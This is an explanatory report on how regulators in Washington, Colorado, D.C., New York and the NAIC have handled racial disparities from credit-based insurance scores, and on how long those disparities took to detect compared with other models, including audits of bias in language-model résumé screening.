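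Thomas ruled against Kreidler because a specific state law let insurers use credit, and his general power over rates could not override it. According to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022), she rejected the insurers' argument that he had acted arbitrarily. Michigan's highest court had reached a similar result in 2010, when it held that the state's regulator had no authority to ban credit scores. A state senator who chaired the insurance committee told the Washington court that such choices were "uniquely the province of the democratically elected legislature." Kreidler agreed that legislators had to settle the issue and did not appeal.

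Thomas also said that pricing by credit has "a disparate impact on communities of color," which Kreidler took as support. She reasoned from the link between race and poverty and cited no measurement of scores or prices in Washington.

Mortgage files show that the 2021 ban, while it lasted, narrowed the gap in homeowners' premiums between people with low and high credit scores. When the ban was paused in 2022, some insurers went back to using credit and others did not.

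### Colorado's law on testing

Colorado's legislature left credit scores legal but gave its insurance commissioner the power to make insurers test them. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) covers outside data about customers, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership, and any model that uses the data. Under the law, using such data is unfair discrimination if three things are true:

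- the data or model is correlated with race or another protected trait;
- its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group;
- the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses.

This combines two older standards. The second condition resembles disparate impact, and the third lets an insurer defend a gap by showing that it follows from losses. Much depends on the meaning of "reasonable", which the law does not define. The FTC found a 10 percent increase for Black customers. An insurer could argue that only the small part of it due to the proxy effect exceeds what losses justify. A critic could answer that the rest is unreasonable too if nobody can explain why credit predicts accidents.

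The law requires the commissioner to write separate rules for each type of insurance after meeting with insurers and consumers. The Colorado Division of Insurance started with life insurance. The division's *You're Invited* announced the first meeting, for February 17, 2022. When the division proposed a governance rule the next year, the American Council of Life Insurers called the approach "extremely prescriptive," as Morelli reported in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The trade group's actuary said the information the draft required would not lead to useful analysis.

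The division adopted a version of that rule in 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers, but not home insurers, from October 2025. Insurers must have a board that oversees their use of outside data, keep written procedures for testing models, and report to the division every year. The final version dropped a proposed requirement that insurers document an evaluation of outside data for bias and disparities, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

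### The draft thresholds

The governance rule refers to statistical tests that the Colorado Division of Insurance has not yet adopted. The division's only published proposal is *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which it released in September 2023 for life insurance. The draft has two stages.

In the first stage, the insurer estimates each applicant's race, then compares approval rates and prices for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for white applicants. It may adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. The test ends if the difference is not statistically significant, if approval rates differ by less than 5 percentage points, or if a group's price is less than 5 percent above the average.

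These thresholds are simple to apply but allow large gaps. If an insurer approved 90 percent of white applicants and 86 percent of similar Black applicants, it would pass, even though Black applicants would be 40 percent more likely to be rejected. An insurer with few minority applicants could pass with a much bigger gap, because a small sample rarely produces a statistically significant result.

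An insurer that exceeds a threshold moves to the second stage, to find the variables responsible. The insurer fits one model of its decisions or prices using all its variables, and a second that adds estimated race. If adding estimated race changes the weight on any outside data variable, the draft treats that variable as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer has to fix the problem.

This resembles the FTC's proxy test, but the FTC modeled claims, while the draft requires a model of the insurer's own decisions. The invented insurer from earlier leaves race out of its model and charges low scorers $492 and high scorers $402. Its minority customers pay $479 on average, about 7 percent more than the overall average of $447, so the insurer has to do the second stage. In a model of its prices, low scorers pay $90 more than high scorers. Adding race doesn't change the $90, because the score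 alone sets the price, so the score passes. But $10 of the $90 is a proxy effect, which an analyst can find only by looking at claims.

A simple regression fits insurers' complicated pricing formulas imperfectly, so adding race would usually change the weights a little. Because the draft sets no minimum size for a change, an insurer could also fail the test for reasons unrelated to proxies. The test could therefore both miss proxies for race and flag variables that are not proxies.

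Five years after the law passed, the division has not replaced the draft, and insurers still have no official test to run. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) allowed life insurers to leave test results out of that year's report but required them to include the results later. In June 2026, the division dropped that deadline and excused life, car and health insurers from the requirement until a testing rule exists, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

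### Estimating race from names and addresses

Colorado's law does not require insurers to ask customers their race, so the draft relies on a statistical method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) to estimate it. The method starts with census tables showing how common each surname is in each racial group, then adjusts the estimate for the racial makeup of the customer's census block and the customer's first name.

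Suppose that half the people with a customer's surname are Black and half are white, so the odds are even. If a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live on the customer's block, the odds that the customer is Black rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If the customer's first name is half as common among Black people as among white people, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, a person's name is unrelated to where they live.

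Such estimates can be right on average and wrong for many individuals. Of 1,000 customers like this one, about 333 would be white, but an analyst who labels each customer with the most likely race would count all 1,000 as Black. If Black customers actually pay $1,000 on average and white customers pay $700, the group labeled Black would pay about $900 on average. The measured gap between that group and correctly labeled white customers would be about $200 instead of $300.

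Errors in race labels can also make a gap look larger. Black customers in mostly white neighborhoods are more likely to be mislabeled than other Black customers. If they also pay less, the average price for people labeled Black will be higher than the true average for Black customers.

Debevoise objected that the method introduces a significant error rate. The American Academy of Actuaries supported Colorado's aim but put the use of BIFSG first among its recommendations on the draft. The objection has some merit when an insurer could face penalties over a gap of 5.1 percent. It is a weaker reason not to measure at all, because mislabeling alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 30 or 40 percent.

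### The District of Columbia measures the gap itself

In Washington, D.C., the regulator did the testing. The Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) had already examined some insurers' car insurance models and found that they worked as intended, but it could not tell whether they unintentionally affected racial groups differently. It then asked every car insurer in the city for records, and 23 companies supplied data on quotes, premiums and losses from 2019 to 2021 (DISB, 2024).

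DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* used BIFSG to estimate each driver's race and assigned the most likely label. DISB published no error rate for these estimates. Among policies covering one driver and one car, Black drivers paid an average of $326 a year more than white drivers. ORCAA then added other factors to a regression one at a time, including age, driving record, marital status, coverage limits and the age of the car. The gap shrank to $271, so these factors together accounted for about a sixth of it.

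DISB set no limit on the size of a gap because it aimed to take a first measurement. It also asked insurers what they had done about possible bias. None reported taking any steps to reduce it before using a rating factor, and none reported checking whether a factor was correlated with race.

The review also provided rare public information about people who asked for a price but did not buy, a group missing from the Texas and FTC studies. About 13 percent of serious quotes led to a purchase. Black consumers received the highest quotes on average, and the gap was similar whether or not they bought. Quotes from agents were lower and differed less by race, but Black consumers were less likely to get their quotes that way. Companies define quotes differently, so DISB called this part of the analysis preliminary.

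The work was slow. DISB requested data in February 2023, and consumer groups were still pressing for the results in April 2024, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Letter Calling for Swift Release of Report on Unfair Bias* (2024). DISB published a draft that May and announced its findings in November.

### New York and the NAIC

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter No. 7, which applies to insurers that use AI or outside consumer data to accept or price customers. These insurers must document a three-step assessment, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). The steps closely follow those of a disparate impact lawsuit, except that the insurer itself has to search for a less discriminatory alternative. The letter also gives customers a stronger right to an explanation than Colorado's rule does, since insurers must disclose all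 the information behind an adverse decision and where it came from.

The NAIC, the state regulators' association, is developing a common set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about their AI systems, data and oversight. Twelve states were to test it from March to September 2026, according to Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. Ten insurers were due to take part, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, and trade groups criticized the project heavily. Regulators don't have to use the questions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). The NAIC planned to adopt a revised version at its fall 2026 meeting, according to Alston & Bird.

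The questions may help an examiner learn which models a company uses and who is responsible for them, but a company could answer them all without comparing prices by race. A separate NAIC group is working on outside data and models used in car and home insurance pricing. It reviewed comments on a proposed framework in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. That work is more relevant to credit scores, which many insurers buy from vendors.

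### What each approach lets outsiders see

| Approach | What insurers must provide | Who sees it | What the public can learn about race |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCOIL model law | Scoring models, notices to customers | Regulator; each customer sees only their own notice | Nothing |
| Ban on credit | Prices without credit | Anyone who can compare prices before and after | Nothing directly |
| Colorado | Governance reports, and test results once a rule exists | Regulator, which may publish combined figures | Nothing so far |
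| D.C. review | Records of quotes, premiums and claims, with names and addresses | Regulator and its auditor, who published averages | The gap in premiums, quotes and losses |
| New York | A documented assessment | The insurer, and the regulator if it asks | Nothing, unless someone publishes it |
| NAIC questions | Answers about models, data and oversight | Examiners in states that use them | Nothing |

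Colorado's law could eventually produce the most detailed evidence, since each insurer would test its own models and variables. But the law treats everything the division receives as a trade secret. Customers cannot get it through a public records request or a subpoena, or use it as evidence in a private lawsuit. Confidentiality may make insurers more willing to report problems. It also means the public will depend on the commissioner to publish results and on the quality of a test that no outsider can repeat.

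Washington's ban produced better public evidence on prices than any of the disclosure rules, but only because economists happened to have mortgage files covering the relevant months. The ban did not require anyone to measure its effects.

D.C.'s insurance regulator, DISB, came closest to measuring how much credit adds to the racial gap, but it did not collect credit scores. Insurers that used scores would have had them, since DISB's definition of a serious quote included pulling data such as credit-based insurance scores. By adding a column for scores to its data request, DISB could have compared race, score, premium and claims for the same drivers, and tested whether companies charged low scorers more than their claims justified.

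## How long detection took, compared with other models

The detection lag is the time from a model's first commercial use to the first public measurement of a given disparity. For insurance scores, it starts in 1993 for home insurance and 1995 for car insurance. Insurers had been able to buy car insurance scores for 29 years when D.C.'s regulator published its figures in 2024.

### The table of lags

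| Step | Lag for homes | Lag for cars | Who did the work | Data | How they got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about race on record, 1997 | 4 years | 2 years | Regulators and consumer representatives | None | |
| First area-level study, 1999 | 6 years | 4 years | Virginia's insurance bureau | Average scores and census figures by ZIP code | From a scoring company |
| First area-level figures, January 2004 | 11 years | 9 years | Missouri's insurance department | Scores by ZIP code from 12 insurers, 2000 census | Asked the 20 largest insurers |
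| First individual-level measurement, December 2004 | 11 years | 9 years | Texas's insurance department | 2 million policies, state driver records | Compulsory request to six insurers after a 2003 law |
| First national study, 2007 | Not covered | 12 years | Federal Trade Commission | 275,509 policies, Social Security race records | Five insurers volunteered the policies |
| First large study of premiums paid by credit score, 2026 | 33 years | Not covered | Economists at the Federal Reserve and two universities | 70 million home insurance records | Mortgage servicers' files |

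The first row gives the date of the earliest written record, but the concern may be older. The NAII quotes the NAIC's 1997 white paper, which noted concerns that credit might be a surrogate for race. Regulators knew of no insurance study that found a disproportionate effect, though they had heard of such studies in other industries.

Virginia's study arguably should not count, because the bureau published a conclusion but no figures. The first public measurement would then be Missouri's, and Texas followed with individual data 11 months later. Much of the nine-year lag for cars therefore passed before anyone published even a rough number.

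The word "first" in the last row also needs qualification. Consumer groups had published their study of home insurance quotes six months earlier. In 2004 the Texas Department of Insurance reported from rate filings that credit alone changed prices by as little as 11 percent at one insurer and as much as 400 percent at another. Americans for Financial Reform cites an earlier analysis of 47 million observations of household insurance spending, which found that homeowners in ZIP codes with more people of color paid more at similar levels of disaster risk. The analysis did not examine why. The 2026 study was new because it measured the effect of credit on a very large number of actual premiums.

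### Other starting dates and other harms

The lags are shorter if counted from when scores became common. In 1999, insurers with 36 percent of Virginia's car insurance market told the state's regulator that they used credit reports to judge new customers. By 2001 the figure was 73 percent, according to the regulator, the Virginia State Corporation Commission. The Texas measurement came about three years after that, and the FTC's about six.

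Either date is defensible. Insurers used the early scores on real customers, and a gap in 1995 mattered to the people it affected. But investigators have little to study when few companies use a model, so the later date is fairer to the regulators.

A third option is to count from the order to investigate. Texas took about a year and a half after its 2003 law, and the FTC took three years and seven months after Congress acted. This measures how fast an agency worked but leaves out the years before the order, which made up most of the delay.

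The definition of harm changes the answer even more.

| Harm | Earliest known public measurement | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic customers have lower scores | Missouri and Texas, 2004 | 9 years for cars, 11 for homes |
| The score partly stands in for race | FTC, 2007, cars only | 12 years for cars, still open for homes |
| Black drivers pay higher premiums, whatever the reason | D.C., 2024, driver by driver | 29 years |
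| Low scorers pay more for the same home coverage | Quotes in 2025, actual premiums in 2026 | 32 to 33 years |
| Black and Hispanic customers pay more because of their scores | None based on actual premiums | 31 years so far for cars, 33 for homes |

Detection took about a decade if the harm is a gap in scores, but it has not happened yet if the harm is the extra money Black and Hispanic customers pay because of their scores. The FTC came close to detecting the second harm when it estimated a 10 percent increase for Black drivers, but it was estimating claims rather than what drivers paid.

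### What slowed the work

The missing race data contributed most to the delay. Kabler, who did Missouri's study, blamed the lack of earlier research mainly on the public not having access to suitable data. In 2002 the American Academy of Actuaries told the NAIC that none of the four papers it had reviewed contained the information needed to judge the effect on protected classes.

Insurers could then use the gap in the evidence as a defense. In 2003 the NAII told Alaska's legislators that the charge of discrimination against minorities was "not backed up by any facts." This was close to true, largely because nobody had yet combined scores with race records.

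A dispute over what to measure took several more years. In 1996, at the NAIC's request, Fair Isaac commissioned the consulting firm Tillinghast to compare scores with loss ratios at nine companies. Tillinghast found at least a 99 percent probability that the two were related at eight of the companies and a 92 percent probability at the ninth. The later studies by Monaghan, EPIC and the University of Texas examined the same relationship.

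Insurers could use their own files to test whether scores predicted losses, and the results supported their position. The question was fair, since a score that predicted nothing would have been indefensible. But by 2002 there was already decent evidence on it. An NAIC working group was considering another study of the same kind, which would not have shown how scores differed by race.

Hays (2003), in *Insurers Attack NAIC Credit Score Study*, reported that when the NAIC considered studying the effect on minorities, two insurance trade groups denounced the idea at a meeting in September. Robert Zeman of the NAII called it a "very flawed proposal." That month the NAIC left such studies to individual states. A study across several states might have approximated national figures well before 2007, although the NAIC would still have had to find race data.

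The effect of voluntary data is harder to judge. It probably saved the Federal Trade Commission time on car insurance, because the five insurers had already assembled their files. For home insurance, the agency used compulsory orders, but the report it had promised for early 2008 apparently never came out.

### What sped it up

The Texas study was the fastest because the state's insurance department had a legal deadline and could demand insurers' records, and another state agency already held race records for most of the drivers. The first report came out two days before the deadline.

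The FTC also had a mandate, but its race records were less complete and harder to match than Texas's. Some of its extra time went to a proxy test and a search for alternative models, which Texas did not do.

Virginia shows that ordering a study does little if the agency doesn't also collect the data needed to answer the question. A state Senate committee requested the bureau's 1999 study, and the legislature requested another in 2015. The second report relied mainly on rate filings, complaint counts and other people's research, and concluded in 2016 that there were "no definitive studies" on whether using credit discriminates against poorer or younger people with poor or no credit history. The legislature had not asked about race that time. A substitute version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1228* (2026), drafted in February, would order the bureau to study insurers' use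 of credit again.

### A health care algorithm

The best-known comparison is an algorithm that US hospitals and health insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied its scores at a large academic hospital. Their records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and included each patient's score, race, medical costs and illnesses.

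"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the program automatically identified patients for extra care, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The score predicted future medical costs about equally well for both groups. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the scores understated how sick Black patients were. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients identified for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

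The hospital was a customer and had both the scores and the patients' records, so the researchers could find the bias without the developer's permission. The developer later repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It also worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

The lag was at least six years, since the hospital was using the scores by 2013, and it may have been as long as the nine years for car insurance. The cases differ more clearly in what happened after someone had the data. The researchers could show that the hospital's score predicted the wrong thing, and hardly anybody would defend giving less help to sicker people. An insurance score is supposed to predict costs, so evidence that it does so equally well for every group would have helped the insurers' case.

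### Car insurance in the United Kingdom

Citizens Advice, a British charity that gives free advice on debt and other problems, published *Discriminatory Pricing* in March 2022. The research started with about 18,000 car insurance costs reported by people who had sought debt help from the charity in 2021. Among them, people of color paid on average about £250 a year more than white people.

The charity then collected 649 quotes through mystery shopping. It found no significant difference between the prices for white shoppers and shoppers of color in the same area. But quotes were about £280 higher for everyone in areas where people of color made up more than half of the population. Citizens Advice reported that crime, road accidents and deprivation did not explain the difference. It had no data on claims, so it could not test whether insurers' costs explained it.

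The project took little more than a year from the first records to publication because the charity's client files already included both ethnicity and spending. How long the harm went undetected is unknown, because insurers had set prices by area for decades and the charity was measuring the result of many companies' models. People who seek help with debt are not typical drivers, which is a good reason to trust the quotes more than the £250 figure.

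### Recent audits of hiring and home insurance

Researchers can test a language model much sooner, because anyone can buy access to it. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores than equally qualified white men. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models had been on sale for roughly two years or less.

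Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, needed even less time. Their tests included a model released only the month before. When they added details such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent.

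The two studies disagree about Black men, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the instructions. Neither shows what happened to real applicants, because an employer may use different instructions or have a person review the scores. The short lag is therefore the time it took to detect a disparity in a test. Measuring the disparity in actual hiring would require employers' records, which may be as hard to get as insurers' records were.

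The 2025 and 2026 quote studies of home insurance did not need any insurer's cooperation, even though the 2025 study covered an estimated 57 percent of the market, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025).

That makes the 32-year lag for the home quotes harder to excuse. Insurers had been filing price schedules with many states for years, so someone could probably have done a smaller version of the study much earlier. Besides access, the study needed someone who wanted the answer and would pay for it.

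### Why some cases went faster

In the hospital and Citizens Advice cases, one organization had records of both race and the outcome. Texas had to combine files from two state agencies and six insurers, but it had the legal power to do so. The language models were quick to test because researchers could invent applicants and choose their names. Outsiders couldn't test a secret insurance score with invented applicants, because they would have needed real credit records or at least the formula.

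Detection also depends on the type of disparity. A test with invented names can show whether a model reacts to names, but it would find no gap in insurance scores, because they do not use names. The main problem with these scores is that real groups have different credit records on average. Measuring the resulting gap in scores between racial groups takes data on real people of known race, even if the model is easy to use.

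These explanations are reasonable guesses from a handful of cases, which differ in too many ways to separate the effect of, say, race records from the effect of public interest.

### The cases nobody found

The cases above include only models whose gaps somebody detected. An average of their detection lags leaves out models with undetected gaps, so it makes detection look faster than it is.

Suppose companies start using ten models in the same year, and all ten have a racial gap. Investigators detect four of the gaps, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, so the average known lag is 5 years. If the other six are still undetected after 20 years, the true average is at least (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 6 × 20) ÷ 10 = 14 years. In practice the calculation is impossible, because nobody knows how many models there are or which have a gap.

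Harm from insurance scores may be easier to detect than harm from most other models. Every state has an insurance regulator that can demand records, and insurers in many states have to file their prices. Few other industries that use predictive models face similar requirements.

Complaints are a poor way to find the missing cases. In the two years to June 2016, Virginia's regulator received 1,873 written complaints about car insurance, and only 14 involved credit. It had received 45 about credit in an earlier two-year period. Given these numbers, the regulator thought it was difficult to conclude that insurers' use of credit unfairly burdened policyholders. By then, insurers with 93.5 percent of the market were using credit. People complain when a price jumps and they know why, as many did in Texas around 2002. Once the practice is routine, prices jump less often, and a customer has no way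 to see a gap between groups.

Some cases within insurance probably went undetected. In November 2003 an Insurance Journal article mocked companies that had rushed out their own scores without knowing what they were doing. One company's "credit score" was the name of the customer's mortgage lender. Mortgage lenders serve very different borrowers, so this rule could easily have produced a racial gap. The article did not name the company, and no study of the rule seems to exist.
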